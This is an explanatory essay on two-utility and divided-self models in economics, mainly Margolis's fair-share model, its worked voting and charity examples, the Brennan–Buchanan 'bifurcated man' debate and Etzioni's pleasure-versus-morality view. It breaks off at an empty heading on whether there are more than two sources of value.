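# Two-utility and divided-self models of moral and social choice

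## What a two-utility model is and which puzzles it answers

In a two-utility model of choice, one person has two separate standards for judging outcomes. One is how good the outcome is for that person, and the other is how good it is for a group or how well it fits with morality. The model also needs a rule for what the person does when the two standards conflict. Economists and social theorists developed the main versions between the 1950s and the 1980s, mostly because the usual economic model, which gives each person a single standard, fitted moral and political behaviour badly.

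The idea is much older. Howard Margolis's *Selfishness, Altruism, and Rationality*, which has the most fully worked-out version, traces it back to Plato's distinction between man as a private individual and man as a citizen. The economist James Meade even hoped for citizens with "a real split personality", selfish in the market and altruistic at the ballot box (quoted in Povey, *The Limits to Altruism*, 2014).

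### Some terms from economics

A preference ranking is one person's ordering of options from best to worst, such as tea, then coffee, then water. Economists usually assume that the person can compare any two options and that the comparisons are consistent, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The numbers for the drinks could be 3, 2 and 1 or 300, 20 and 1, since only the order matters.

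Musialik and Musialik (2019), in *Multiple utility concepts*, describe two ways of reading those numbers. An older reading takes them as measures of satisfaction, while the reading now standard is that they only record the ranking. The difference matters once a person has two utility functions, because numbers that only record an order can't be meaningfully added to numbers from another ranking. A model that weighs one utility against another therefore needs a common scale as well as two rankings.

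Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of something. The first slice of pizza does more for a hungry person than the fifth, and an extra dollar usually matters less to people the more money they already have.

A public good, such as a street lamp, benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. A free rider enjoys the lamp and leaves the neighbours to pay. If every household does this, the street stays dark, although each would rather have paid its share than have no lamp. Povey argues that in large groups only compulsion or altruism can supply public goods, and that compulsion doesn't remove the need for altruism. Courts and police are public goods too, so at some point somebody must have helped to set them up without being forced to.

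### Why vote?

About 154 million people, or 65.3% of citizens of voting age, voted in the American presidential election of November 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025). What did each of them get in return for the time they gave up to vote?

A vote changes the result only if it is decisive, so its expected value to a self-interested voter is the chance that it is decisive multiplied by the value to that voter of the preferred candidate winning. In *What is The Probability Your Vote will Make a Difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that chance in 2008 at 1 in 60 million for the average American voter and about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Eric Neyman estimated it at 1 in 3 million for a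 vote in Pennsylvania, and at about 1 in 1 million when he repeated the calculation a week before the election.

Suppose, generously, that the right winner is worth $10,000 to the voter personally. If the chance of one vote deciding the election is 1 in 60 million, the vote is worth a sixtieth of a cent to the voter. If the chance is 1 in 1 million, it is worth one cent. Either amount is too small to justify the walk to the polling station.

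The expected benefit of voting is much larger for a voter who cares about other people. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million residents, the stake is $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth $500. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, reports a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that generalizes the point. The proof assumes an election with no electoral college or other intermediate level, and a forecast of the vote share that has a single peak. Under these assumptions, the chance of casting the decisive vote can't be much below 1 in the number of voters, unless one side is nearly certain to win. The number of people affected grows about as fast as the chance shrinks. So voting does some good on balance roughly when the preferred candidate is worth more to the average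 citizen than the vote costs the voter.

This explains part of the puzzle, for close elections. It does little to explain why people turn out when the result is hardly in doubt, as in California, where many millions vote for president even though Gelman puts the chance of a tie at far below 1 in 20 million. Gelman also doesn't think such calculations are the reason people vote. They show only that voting can make sense for someone who cares about the result for others.

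### Why give to a large charity?

Individual Americans gave $394.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). A purely selfish person would leave the giving to others. The obvious explanation is that donors care about the people they help. Economists call one version of this Becker altruism, after Gary Becker. In this version, the donor's utility depends partly on other people's utility.

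With that repair, the small size of a single gift is no longer puzzling in itself. Fifty dollars buys the same number of blankets however many other people donate, and Povey notes that the free-rider problem doesn't arise for fully impartial altruists, who value a gain to anybody as much as that person does. The problem lies in how a Becker altruist should react when circumstances change.

David Friedman's *More on Altruism* sets out an argument of Margolis's with round numbers. A donor earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 of it to the Red Cross, stopping when another dollar would add as much to the donor's utility at home as at the charity. If the donor then gets a $10,000 raise, a dollar at home is worth a little less than before, so some of the raise should go to the Red Cross. Suppose the donor gives $1,000 of it. Spread over 10,000 recipients, that is ten cents each, which changes their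 lives so little that they need the next dollar almost exactly as much as the last one. So the donor keeps giving until nearly the whole raise is gone. By the same reasoning, a pay cut would come almost entirely out of the donation, but real donors don't respond to raises or pay cuts in this way.

In a second example of Margolis's, which appears in the blog post *68. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 1*, Smith is about to give $10 to a favourite charity when he learns that somebody else has just given it $10. If Smith only wanted the charity to be $10 richer, he now has what he wanted and can keep his money. Again, real donors seldom react that strongly.

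These two examples are opposite extremes of one constraint, although they seem to conflict, since a donor who gives away a whole raise because the need is as great as ever would hardly give less because a stranger gave $10. Suppose that a donor who cares only about the charity's total and their own spending money loses $10 of income on the same day that a stranger gives the charity an extra $10. By giving $10 less, the donor can keep both amounts the same as before. That was the best position available before, and it still is. So, for small changes, the share of a raise that the donor gives away and the share of a stranger's gift that the donor offsets by giving less must add up to 100%. Someone who gives away 10% of each raise would have to give 90 cents less for every extra dollar that a stranger gave.

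Friedman and the blog post both appeal to common observation here, without figures. A formal result points the same way. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that if donors care only about the total that a charity receives, the fraction of people who give shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. Each person can rely on the gifts of more and more others, until only the keenest donors are left. Andreoni later named the American Red Cross and National Public Radio as cases that the model doesn't fit.

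Margolis concluded that people have two kinds of altruism. Goods altruism is wanting others to have more, whoever provides it. Participation altruism is wanting to have done one's own share, apart from the result. If a stranger gives $10, or one's preferred candidate wins a safe seat without one's vote, that can satisfy goods altruism but not participation altruism.

### The general form

Someone can recognise both kinds of altruism and still believe in a single utility function, but a two-utility model splits that function in two. The self-interested utility, S, scores outcomes by how good they are for the person choosing, and the group-interested utility, G, scores them by how good that person thinks they are for the group. An allocation rule then turns S and G into one choice.

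The words "that person thinks" matter. A teetotaller's G may rank a town without pubs highest, whatever the rest of the town would say. Crawl Across the Ocean's *69. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 2* (2010), another blog post on Margolis's book, lists four assumptions that Margolis found buried in the standard model:

- The person is narrowly self-interested.
- The person cares only about who ends up with which goods, and not about how they came by them.
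- The person thinks that what is best for society is for everyone to get what they want.
- The person has only one utility function.

A two-utility model has to give up the first and the last. It can keep or reject the middle two, and a model with one utility function can also reject them.

When S and G favour the same option, the allocation rule has nothing to do. It matters when they conflict. Suppose that a town has asked for volunteers to clean up a park on Saturday, and a resident is considering three options. Staying at home scores 10 on S and 0 on G. Helping for two hours scores 7 and 4. Helping all day scores 2 and 8. (These numbers assume a common scale, which not every theorist would grant.) What the resident does depends on the rule:

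- Fixed weight: the resident picks the option with the highest value of S + θG, where θ is the same on every occasion. With θ at one half the resident stays at home, with θ at 1 the resident helps for two hours, and with θ at 2 the resident helps all day.
- A weight that moves with past giving, which is Margolis's rule: the more the resident has already done for the group, the more good a further hour must do before it goes to the group. Someone who has cleaned the park three Saturdays running stays at home, and someone who has done nothing all year turns up.
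- Strict priority or constraint: G comes first. Under strict priority the resident helps all day, and S would only break a tie. Under a constraint, G rules out whatever falls below some minimum and S chooses among the rest. If the minimum is 3, the resident helps for two hours.
- No stated rule: the resident has both standards and settles the conflict somehow. Nothing follows about Saturday.

Theorists don't always say which of these they have in mind. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni wrote that people seek a balance between their moral commitments and their pleasures, but he gave no formula for it. Musialik and Musialik think that in his examples morality works as a constraint on the pursuit of satisfaction. They also describe another possibility, from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who treated a choice as the outcome of a game between parts of the person, each pursuing its own value. These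 parts need no common scale, but the choice depends on the rules of the game, which the theorist has to specify.

### A different division of the person

Economists also use divided-self models to explain failures of self-control, such as when a smoker wants a cigarette now but wants to have quit by next year. In Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's "planner-doer" model, a far-sighted planner tries to manage a series of short-sighted doers, one for each period. The planner and doers all care about the same person's welfare but disagree about when it should come. S and G differ in whose good they count, and they can conflict even at a single moment.

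The two divisions can occur together or separately. Someone may want to give blood, know that next month will do just as well, and say the same thing next month. But a person with perfect self-control may still be torn between a holiday and a donation, and a complete egoist may still fail to give up smoking. Margolis also treated the two separately, and discussed the connection with Thomas Schelling's work on the "inner struggle" for self-control in an appendix.

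### Where the theories part

Four writers represent the main versions. Margolis's model has two utility functions and an explicit rule for dividing resources between them. Etzioni (1986), in *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception*, holds that there are at least two sources of value, pleasure and morality, and that neither reduces to the other. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people have as private individuals from those they have when they judge impartially. Amartya Sen, also an economist, argued that people sometimes act from commitment, which means following a principle even when it does not serve their own welfare. He also proposed that people can rank their own preference rankings, for example from most to least moral.

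The view opposed to all four is that one utility function is enough if it includes moral considerations. Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, calls this an extended-utility representation. Andreoni (1990) gave a well-known example in which donors get a "warm glow" from the act of giving itself.

The disagreement is easiest to see in the fixed-weight rule, S + θG, which has two parts but is also a single function that includes G. Isaac asks the other side how giving a person a second utility differs from giving the same person one more taste. One possible answer is that people do something no single function could reproduce, perhaps because the weight between S and G shifts in a way that a fixed formula misses. Another is that the choices may look the same, but the two functions still exist as a fact about how people reason or what they value.

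## Margolis's fair-share model

Margolis opened his book with a challenge from the sociologist James Coleman, which *68. Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 1* quotes at length. Economists assume that people act in their own interest, but people also act for a household, and some risk their lives for a country. Economists can easily rescue the assumption by counting whatever someone acts for as that person's interest, but Coleman saw that the theory would then fit any behaviour and be untestable. He asked for a theory of when people will act for something larger than themselves.

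The fair-share model is Margolis's answer. He published it in an article in 1981 and worked it out at book length in 1982.

### Two selves and two rules

Margolis assigns the two utility functions to two selves inside an imaginary person called Smith: S-Smith, who judges by S, and G-Smith, who judges by G. Smith has a limited amount of money or time, which he divides between S-Smith's purposes and G-Smith's. The amount he has spent on himself is s, and the amount he has spent on the group is g.

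Two rules govern the split. Margolis states them in the first person, in a passage that Crawl Across the Ocean quotes. Put in terms of Smith, they are:

- The larger the share of his resources that Smith has already spent on the group, the more weight he gives to his own interests when he spends the next dollar.
- The more good the next dollar would do for the group, compared with what it would do for Smith himself, the more he tends to spend it on the group.

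To turn the rules into an equation, let S' be what the next dollar would add to S if Smith spent it on himself, and G' what it would add to G if he spent it on the group. The ratio G'/S' is then how much more the dollar is worth to G-Smith than to S-Smith. The weight, W, is the hurdle that this ratio has to clear. If G'/S' is above W, Smith gives the dollar away, and if it is below W, he keeps it. He is in balance when

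W = G'/S'

and W rises with the participation ratio, g/s.

Smith gets to this balance one dollar at a time. With each dollar he gives, his participation ratio goes up, and W with it. He also has less left for himself, so the next dollar matters more to S-Smith and G'/S' falls. The hurdle is rising and the ratio is falling, so at some point they meet, and there he stops. (Crawl Across the Ocean describes the balance as the point where the two marginal values are equal. That is only right when W is 1. If W is 2, the last dollar that Smith gives is worth twice as much to G-Smith as to S-Smith.)

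In Margolis's model, how W changes matters more than its size, which means little by itself. If we measured G in units half as large, every G' would double, and W would have to double too for Smith to make the same choices. The model therefore needs a common scale, as the fixed-weight rule did.

The equation also includes both of Margolis's kinds of altruism. Goods altruism is in G', which depends on how well off the group already is, and participation altruism is in W, which depends on what Smith himself has done. When a stranger gives $10 to Smith's favourite charity, G' may drop a little because the need is smaller. But the gift doesn't count towards Smith's own share, so his participation ratio and W stay the same.

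A reader commenting on Friedman's post about altruism reached much the same idea without algebra, guessing that people who have recently given a lot will turn down even an unusually good opportunity to give more. This is one person's impression, but it is the kind of everyday observation that Margolis wanted a model to fit.

### A worked example

The functions in this example are for illustration. Nobody estimated them from data, and their only merit is that they keep the arithmetic short.

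Let S = ln s, the natural logarithm of what Smith spends on himself. Then S' = 1/s, so the next dollar adds 0.02 to S when he is spending $50 on himself and only 0.01 when he is spending $100. Let G' be 0.02 per dollar however much he gives, which is roughly right for a charity so large that one person's gift doesn't dent the need. And let W = 1 + 8g/s. The balance W = G'/S' becomes

1 + 8g/s = 0.02s

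With an income of $100, g is 100 − s. Substituting this and multiplying through by s gives 0.02s² + 7s = 800, and the positive solution is s = 90.75. So Smith keeps $90.75 and gives $9.25, and his W is about 1.815.

The table repeats the calculation for other incomes. The last column shows what Smith would give if W stayed at 1.815 whatever he had already done.

| Income | Keeps | Gives | W | Gives if W stays at 1.815 |
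|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50.00 | $0 | 1.00 | $0 |
| $90 | $83.12 | $6.88 | 1.66 | $0 |
| $100 | $90.75 | $9.25 | 1.815 | $9.25 |
| $110 | $98.18 | $11.82 | 1.96 | $19.25 |
| $200 | $157.60 | $42.40 | 3.15 | $109.25 |

When his income rises from $100 to $110, Smith keeps about three-quarters of the increase. With a fixed weight he would give it all away. If W were fixed at 1.815, 0.02s would have to equal 1.815, so he would keep $90.75 and give anything above that to the group. If his income fell from $100 to $90, he would donate nothing. This is an algebraic version of the Red Cross argument about donors with only goods altruism.

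The argument depends on G' being flat, so it applies to large charities and much less to small ones. Suppose a donor supports a single student and has only goods altruism. S and G are the logarithms of the donor's spending and the student's, and W is fixed at 9. With an income of $100, the donor keeps $90 and gives $10; with $110, the donor keeps $99 and gives $11. This looks normal, but the donor's response to a stranger's gift reveals that they have only goods altruism. If somebody else sends the student $10, the donor cuts their own gift from $10 to $1.

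In the previous section's terms, this donor passes on 10% of a raise and offsets 90% of a stranger's gift, which adds up to the 100% that goods altruism requires. The Smith in the table passes on about a quarter of a raise. He offsets none of a stranger's gift, since G' is flat and W depends only on his own giving, for a total of about 25%. The rule's real achievement is that it lets a donor respond moderately to a raise and hardly at all to other people's gifts.

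A single utility function of s and g could reproduce every row of the table, as Isaac's argument would lead one to expect.

The model also predicts that richer people will give away a larger share of their income as well as a larger amount. This doesn't depend on the particular functions used here, provided that G' is flat and each extra dollar matters less to S-Smith than the one before. If a raise led Smith to spend less on himself, his participation ratio and W would rise while G'/S' fell, and he would be out of balance. So he must spend more on himself. That raises G'/S', and W must rise to match it, which happens only if g/s rises. In the example, Smith gives 9% of an income of $100, 21% of $200 and 52% of $1,000. Few rich people give away half of what they earn, so a realistic W would have to climb more steeply.

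Crawl Across the Ocean recounts a speculation about caste that Margolis based on this prediction. In an early society, the people most disposed to act for the group organize the irrigation or the defence. They keep part of the gains and grow richer. Because they are richer, they put a larger share of their resources into public affairs and gain more power. After some generations, nobles and commoners seem to have different motives, although everyone started with the same two selves.

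The model also leaves open what counts as spending on the group, and this gap is harder to fill. The government might take $5 of Smith's $100 in tax and spend it on the cause he already supports. If he counts the tax towards his share, he cuts his donation from $9.25 to $4.25. If he doesn't, he gives $8.04, as he would with an income of $95. The equation allows both, so any test of the model has to settle beforehand whether the tax counts. Margolis has an appendix on coerced and voluntary spending.

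### The Darwinian argument

To explain why people would have a rule like this, Margolis argued that natural selection could sustain limited altruism more easily than unlimited altruism. Selfish people can exploit an altruist who never keeps track of past sacrifices more easily than they can exploit a fair-sharer.

If Smith's neighbours stop contributing, so that the need doubles and G' rises from 0.02 to 0.04, Smith, still on $100, raises his gift from $9.25 to $21.20. With W fixed at 1.815, he would raise it to about $54.60. Free riders can therefore get more out of Smith by doing less, but far less than they could get out of a donor with a fixed weight. Smith's rule counts only what he has done himself, so he doesn't have to check whether his neighbours are doing their part.

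But to survive natural selection, Smith has to do as well as his selfish neighbours, not just lose less than an unlimited altruist. Within any one group, he does worse than they do. Charles Darwin recognised this difficulty in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that a tribe whose members were ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes, but that the men readiest to sacrifice themselves would often leave no children.

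A small example shows how both can be true. Two villages have ten people each, and everyone starts with 10 units of food. Each fair-sharer gives 1 unit to their village's common project, which turns it into 3 units that all ten villagers share equally. One village has eight fair-sharers and the other has two. In the first village, fair-sharers end up with 11.4 units and selfish people with 12.4. In the second, they end up with 9.6 and 10.6. Selfish people are 1 unit ahead in each village, but across both villages fair-sharers average 11.04 units and selfish people 10.96, because most fair-sharers live in the village with the larger project.

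If more food means more surviving children, fair-sharers gain ground overall, but the result is fragile. With six fair-sharers in one village and four in the other, they average 10.56 against 11.44 for selfish people. Even in the favourable case, their share of each village keeps shrinking, so their success lasts only if people keep settling with others of their own type, or if generous villages regularly replace selfish ones.

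If each altruist gives up 5 units instead of 1, the gap between the two types becomes five times as large in both cases, and the same type stays ahead. So a limit on altruism changes how fast it spreads or dies out, but not which of the two happens, at least while losing each unit harms the giver equally. The limit helps more when later sacrifices harm the giver more than earlier ones, as when the fifth unit is somebody's last meal. That is plausible, and it gives Margolis a reason why selection would favour *limited* altruism. But selection between groups, or a similar process that brings altruists together, must first make altruism viable.

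Biologists have disagreed about group selection for decades. In the 1960s John Maynard Smith and George Williams argued that it requires implausible assumptions. Alejandro Rosas, writing in the journal *Zygon*, holds that biological altruism and group selection "stand or fall together". On this view, helping relatives or trading favours doesn't count as biological altruism, because ordinary selection on individuals can explain it. In Robert Trivers's theory of reciprocal altruism, for example, the helper bears no net cost in the long run.

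Margolis could have treated fair-sharing as a long-term investment in other people's favours, but his model would then have lost its distinction between G-Smith and S-Smith, since G-Smith would just be a more patient S-Smith. He also disliked this kind of explanation. Margolis (2002), in *Altruism and Darwinian rationality*, complained of an "apparently unending quest" to reduce social motivation to a roundabout form of self-interest.

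Group selection has since won new supporters, partly because people in economic experiments often give up money for others. Price (2008), reviewing two books that infer group selection from such behaviour, objected to the inference and saw problems in the data. The objection to the inference seems right as far as it goes, because several other theories also explain why people are generous today.

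The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2016) report a more precise result. In simplified mathematical settings, they find that natural selection favours people who combine self-interest with a Kantian morality, giving some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In their main model, that weight equals the degree to which people meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance. If people meet at random, the weight is zero and only selfishness is stable. This supports the idea that evolution could produce a mixture of two motives. It gives less support to Margolis's rule, because the weight in Alger and Weibull's model is fixed by how people meet and doesn't depend on how much they have already given.

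### Why Smith votes, and why he doesn't study first

In the earlier calculation, a vote was worth $500 to the country because $30 billion was at stake and the vote had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. To apply the model, assume that voting takes half an hour, which Smith values at $15, and that a dollar for any resident counts as much in G as a dollar for Smith counts in S.

With a W of 1.815, Smith votes if the expected gain to the group is more than about $27, which requires at least a 1 in 1.1 billion chance of casting the deciding vote. If he had never done anything for the group, his W would be 1 and a chance of 1 in 2 billion would be enough. If he had given away as much as he had kept, his W would be 9 and he would need a chance of about 1 in 220 million. In all three cases, he would vote if the chance were 1 in 60 million. Past giving hardly matters in a close election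 because the stakes for the group are so large. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) explains turnout through voters' concern for other people's well-being, without a weight that changes with past giving.

The model also explains why many voters know little about the candidates. Suppose Smith is 80% sure which candidate is better. His vote is then worth $300 to the group, since there is a 20% chance that it does $500 of harm. Twenty hours of reading might make him 90% sure and raise that value to $400, a gain of $100. But the twenty hours would cost him $600, and at his W the group would have to gain almost $1,100 to justify them. So he votes without doing the reading. This fits Margolis's description of being "a rather casual decision maker, as a voter".

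Voting in safe seats is harder for the model to explain, although participation altruism seemed to suit people who vote when the result is certain. In the equation, Smith's past giving only sets the threshold that a vote must meet. If the vote does almost nothing for the group, G' is close to zero, which makes that threshold hard to meet.

One repair is to let W start near zero, so that people who have done nothing for the group will do the first useful thing that comes along, however slight. But then party volunteers and regular donors should be the least likely to turn out in a hopeless race, which is hard to believe. Margolis could reply that W rises at different rates in different people, and that volunteers are people whose W rises slowly. That is reasonable, but then comparing different people can't refute the model, and testing it requires following the same person over time. Another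 repair is to say that Smith values a high turnout for the country's sake, since his vote is certain to raise turnout by one.

### The bifurcated man

The economist James Buchanan helped found public choice theory, which applies economic analysis to politics. According to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), he held that voters and office-holders have the same motives in politics as in the market, mainly narrow self-interest. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock wrote of a "paradox of bifurcated man". A theorist who expects a shopkeeper to be selfish in business but public-spirited in politics seems to treat one person as two.

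Margolis answered them in his 1982 book. Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan made a much more detailed case in 1985, which is the better test of his answer even though he wasn't replying to it.

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) argue that anyone studying what happens when a service moves from the market to the government should change one thing at a time. If the analyst also assumes that people become kinder when they enter government, any difference in the results could come from the new rules or from the new assumption. People may in fact behave differently in the two settings, but the analyst has to explain this by how the rules change what people give up by choosing each option. Brennan and Buchanan accept that this argument favours any single model of behaviour over two, and doesn't show that the single model should be a selfish one.

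Brennan and Buchanan have other arguments for assuming selfishness. A homeowner draws up a contract with a builder as if the builder were a rogue, even if he is probably honest, because the contract is there for the case in which he isn't. They think constitutions should work the same way.

They add that bad behaviour does more harm than good behaviour does good. In their example, half of all monopolists charge the full monopoly price and half charge the competitive price out of public spirit, so the average monopolist charges a price halfway between. With a straight demand curve, the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output. An analyst who treats every monopolist as average will therefore put the loss at a quarter of the full monopoly loss, when the true average is a half. An analyst who wants to use a single type of monopolist has to assume one greedier than average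 to get the right answer.

A fairly small number of selfish players can also make everyone act selfishly. Brennan and Buchanan describe a game in which cheating gains a player $1 if the other player cooperates and $20 if the other player cheats. Players who value a dollar for the other person at ten cents will cooperate with each other. But if they don't know whom they are facing, they will cooperate only if they expect about 90% of the others to do so. Political office, like a monopoly at auction, also tends to go to whoever wants it most, and that may well be someone who wants to control how other people live.

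Margolis replies that one person with one set of motives can behave in both ways because the opportunities differ. A producer in a competitive market can do little except make what customers will pay for. Margolis mentions Ford's experience of promoting car safety features in the mid-1950s. If a factory owner pays for a filter that rivals don't buy, customers may go to the rivals and the river may end up no cleaner. G' is close to zero, so the owner maximizes profit. The same person in high office can affect millions of people with one decision. An extra evening of work that costs the official $100 and improves a programme by $1 for each of 100,000 people has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, far above anybody's plausible W.

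Margolis's model gives each person two motives, but it is as symmetrical as a model with one, so it fully meets Brennan and Buchanan's demand about method. S, G and the rule for W are the same in the market and in office, and only the price of doing good changes. Brennan and Buchanan say that economists should explain differences in behaviour by differences in relative prices.

Officials in Margolis's model also act selfishly at times. Smith, whose W is 1.815, would accept a favour worth $1,000 to him if it cost the public $1,500, but not if it cost the public $2,000. Office gives him more chances both to do good and to enrich himself, and his choice depends on the ratio of what the public stands to gain or lose to what he does. Crawl Across the Ocean argues that Margolis should have given more weight to competition, since its absence in government leaves officials free to serve the public.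 The same freedom also allows them to enrich themselves at the public's expense.

The same blog counts in Margolis's favour an experiment in which people cooperated at very different rates in the same game, depending on whether the experimenters called it the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". But the model can explain this result only if the name changes whom the players count as their group, or what they expect the other player to do. Otherwise G', S' and W should all stay the same, because the name changes neither the payoffs nor what the players have given before.

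Margolis's reply does not defeat the arguments about constitutions, since it may be wise to plan for knaves even if most officials are like Smith. But Brennan and Buchanan grant that strict rules also tie the hands of well-meaning officials. A balanced-budget amendment, for instance, could stop a far-sighted government from steadying the economy. The case for such rules is therefore weaker the more officials there are like Smith. Brennan and Buchanan also grant that pure self-interest has trouble explaining why people vote in large electorates, volunteer to defend their country or pay income tax voluntarily. They defend the assumption as a "useful fiction" for designing institutions, whereas Margolis wanted a model that explains what people do.

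### Neither selfish nor exploited

Brennan and Buchanan's cheating game exposes a weakness in the 1982 model. They suggest that people stop cooperating when they see someone else getting away with more than a fair share. Smith doesn't react that way. He counts his own contributions, and he gives more if other people's free riding increases the need.

In the 2000s Margolis returned to the model under the name NSNX, for "neither selfish nor exploited". The name fits the two original rules. Smith gives when the group would gain enough, so he isn't selfish, and each gift raises the hurdle for the next, which limits how far others can exploit him. Margolis (2004), in *Cognition and Extended (NSNX) Rational Choice*, presents NSNX as a neo-Darwinian model of cooperation and tests it on archived data from public-goods experiments.

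The book-length version, *Cognition and Extended Rational Choice* (Margolis 2007), keeps the dual utilities and begins again from Darwin's remarks on the origins of morality. It gives much more space to what other people do, with chapters on norms, cascades and the Schelling diagram. Thomas Schelling's diagram plots what a person gets from cooperating and from not cooperating against the number of others who cooperate.

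Ten households on a street facing a flood could fill sandbags, which would take each of them $10 worth of effort. A lone household achieves nothing, but when n others are already at work, one more adds $4n of protection for the street. If every household has Smith's W of 1.815, each joins only if the gain exceeds $18.15. Four others at work are too few, because the gain is $16, but five are enough, because it is $20. So the street can settle with all ten households filling sandbags or with none, even though their motives are the same in both cases. If five start for any reason, the rest follow. The 1982 equation already allows this, because G' can depend on what others do, but one has to consider all the households together to see it.

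The larger change is the attention to cognition. Margolis came to think that people's intuitions about a situation can mislead them, as they do in well-known cognitive illusions, and that this is most likely in settings far from everyday experience, such as a laboratory game with strangers and tokens. Someone who contributes nothing in such a game may have a high W, or may have misread the game as a contest. This helps explain puzzling experimental results, but it also makes the model harder to refute, because a misreading can explain away a choice that contradicts the equation. In 2004 Margolis reported that each of three tests supported a conjecture from the model and that each also revealed a "cognitive complication".

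## Etzioni's two irreducible sources of value

Margolis's S and G differ only in whose good they count. Etzioni instead distinguished pleasure from morality, first in his 1986 article and again in his book *The Moral Dimension* (1988).

Morality in this sense covers more than the good of a group. Rowen and Dietrich (2004), in *Incorporating Ethics into Economics*, give the example of religious fasting. A fast may benefit nobody else, so it might not count toward Margolis's G at all, but a believer can still feel bound to keep it.

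Etzioni's favourite example is someone who would like to see a film but ought to visit a friend in hospital. A person choosing between a film and a dinner compares two pleasures. Etzioni thought that choosing between the film and the visit is a different kind of problem, and that economists overlook the difference when they describe both choices as maximizing utility.

### Three meanings of utility

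Part of the trouble, in Etzioni's view, is that economists use the word "utility" in three ways.

The oldest meaning of "utility" is pleasure, as in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's work. If utility is pleasure, Clara will go to the film unless she expects to enjoy the visit more or to gain something from it later. Etzioni objected that people often do what they think is right even when it means giving up real pleasure. Anyone who explains choices by pleasure alone has to treat these cases as mistakes or look for a hidden reward.

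Interdependent utility is another name for Becker's altruism. Clara may visit a friend because making the friend happier makes Clara happier too. Etzioni complained that theorists can extend the idea to cover anything. Suppose the friend is sedated and will never know that Clara came. A theorist can say that Clara enjoys being loyal. If she says she hated the visit, the theorist can say that she was avoiding guilt.

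In *Happiness is the Wrong Metric* (2018), which restates his argument, Etzioni collects explanations of this sort. Thomas Hobbes reportedly said he gave money to a beggar only to relieve his own misery at the sight of the man. The economists Corry Azzi and Ronald Ehrenberg explained churchgoing partly by the hope of "afterlife consumption".

The complaint that such theories fit any behavior is fair when a theorist adds the satisfaction after seeing what someone did. It is less fair to Becker altruism in its plain form, which makes a definite, testable prediction about how donors respond to strangers' gifts, although that prediction seems to be false.

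Etzioni used "X-utility" for the remaining meaning, now standard in economics, in which utility only records a ranking. If Clara visits her friend, the visit has more X-utility than her alternatives. Gary Becker took roughly this approach when he wrote that people maximize welfare "as they conceive it", which could include loyalty, spite or masochism.

Etzioni had two objections to X-utility. One, which Coleman also made, is that such a theory fits any behaviour. Etzioni (2011), in *Behavioral Economics*, gives the example of a man who has never drunk wine and never meant to, but suddenly buys a bottle. Some economists would say he must have had a good reason, or he wouldn't have bought it. Etzioni quotes George Stigler, who warned other economists that one can always find a reason for what people do, and that this turns utility into a tautology.

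Economists have a partial answer, because a ranking has to fit many choices at once. Suppose Clara visits her friend when a cinema ticket costs $10, but goes to the film in otherwise identical circumstances when the ticket costs $15. If she likes having more money, no stable ranking fits both choices. But Etzioni, drawing on the historian of economics Philip Mirowski, points out that one can always say her tastes changed in between. So X-utility has content only if one assumes that tastes stay the same.

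Etzioni's other objection is that X-utility merges things that social scientists need to keep apart. Clara could rank her evenings by how much she would enjoy them or by what she ought to do, and the rankings would differ. A single ranking of what she actually does leaves out a fact she could easily tell us, that she went to the hospital although she would rather have seen the film. I think this is the better objection because it holds even if the ranking predicts her behaviour perfectly. Still, an economist who only wants to forecast the number of hospital visitors may not need that fact, and Isaac's question about what a second utility adds beyond one more taste remains open.

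### Satisfaction and affirmation

Etzioni used the word "affirmation" for what people seek when they try to live up to their moral commitments. He asked readers to compare how they feel after a great meal or a massage with how they feel after a long night beside a sick friend or a weekend with a colicky baby. He thought anyone who paid attention would notice that these feelings are very different, even though people may call both "satisfaction".

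Etzioni avoided the word "obligation" because it suggested to him a demand from outside, and he meant what people themselves believe they ought to do. He avoided "virtuous" because it would imply that the act is good, and a jihadist who kills people may also feel that he has done his duty. "Affirmation" describes a motive without implying that it is good, much as G scores outcomes by what a person thinks is good for the group.

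Etzioni denies that affirmation is a kind of pleasure mainly because it usually hurts. People who fast, donate bone marrow or speak out against the powerful give up comfort, and sometimes much more. But pain alone doesn't prove the point, since people also go to the dentist for their own good. The argument needs cases in which nothing later makes up for the pain.

Etzioni's best example is people who care for a spouse with Alzheimer's disease. They can't be doing it to receive care later, because the patient won't recover, or to receive gratitude, because many patients eventually stop recognizing them. A good reputation or a warm glow seems a small reward for years of exhausting work. Several spouses Etzioni asked told him that staying was the right thing to do. He concedes that there is little data on how many spouses stay.

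This argument by elimination works well for trade and gratitude, but less well for guilt. In a standard philosophical example, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Egoists reply that he instantly saw that a lifetime of shame would be worse than death. Etzioni answers that if the soldier said he acted from duty, the egoist would have to claim that he was lying or deluded. He makes a similar point about money: when somebody gives $100,000 to charity, economists infer $100,000 worth of warm glow from the gift, but nobody measures it.

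A simpler reply about guilt is that Clara would feel guilty at the cinema only because she believes she should be at the hospital. Her guilt depends on a moral standard and can't replace it. But the standard might influence her choice by making the film less enjoyable, and in that case a single utility function that includes guilt could describe what she does. The reply supports Etzioni's claim that morality is a separate source of value, but it doesn't show that describing choice requires two utility functions.

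### Why stop at two?

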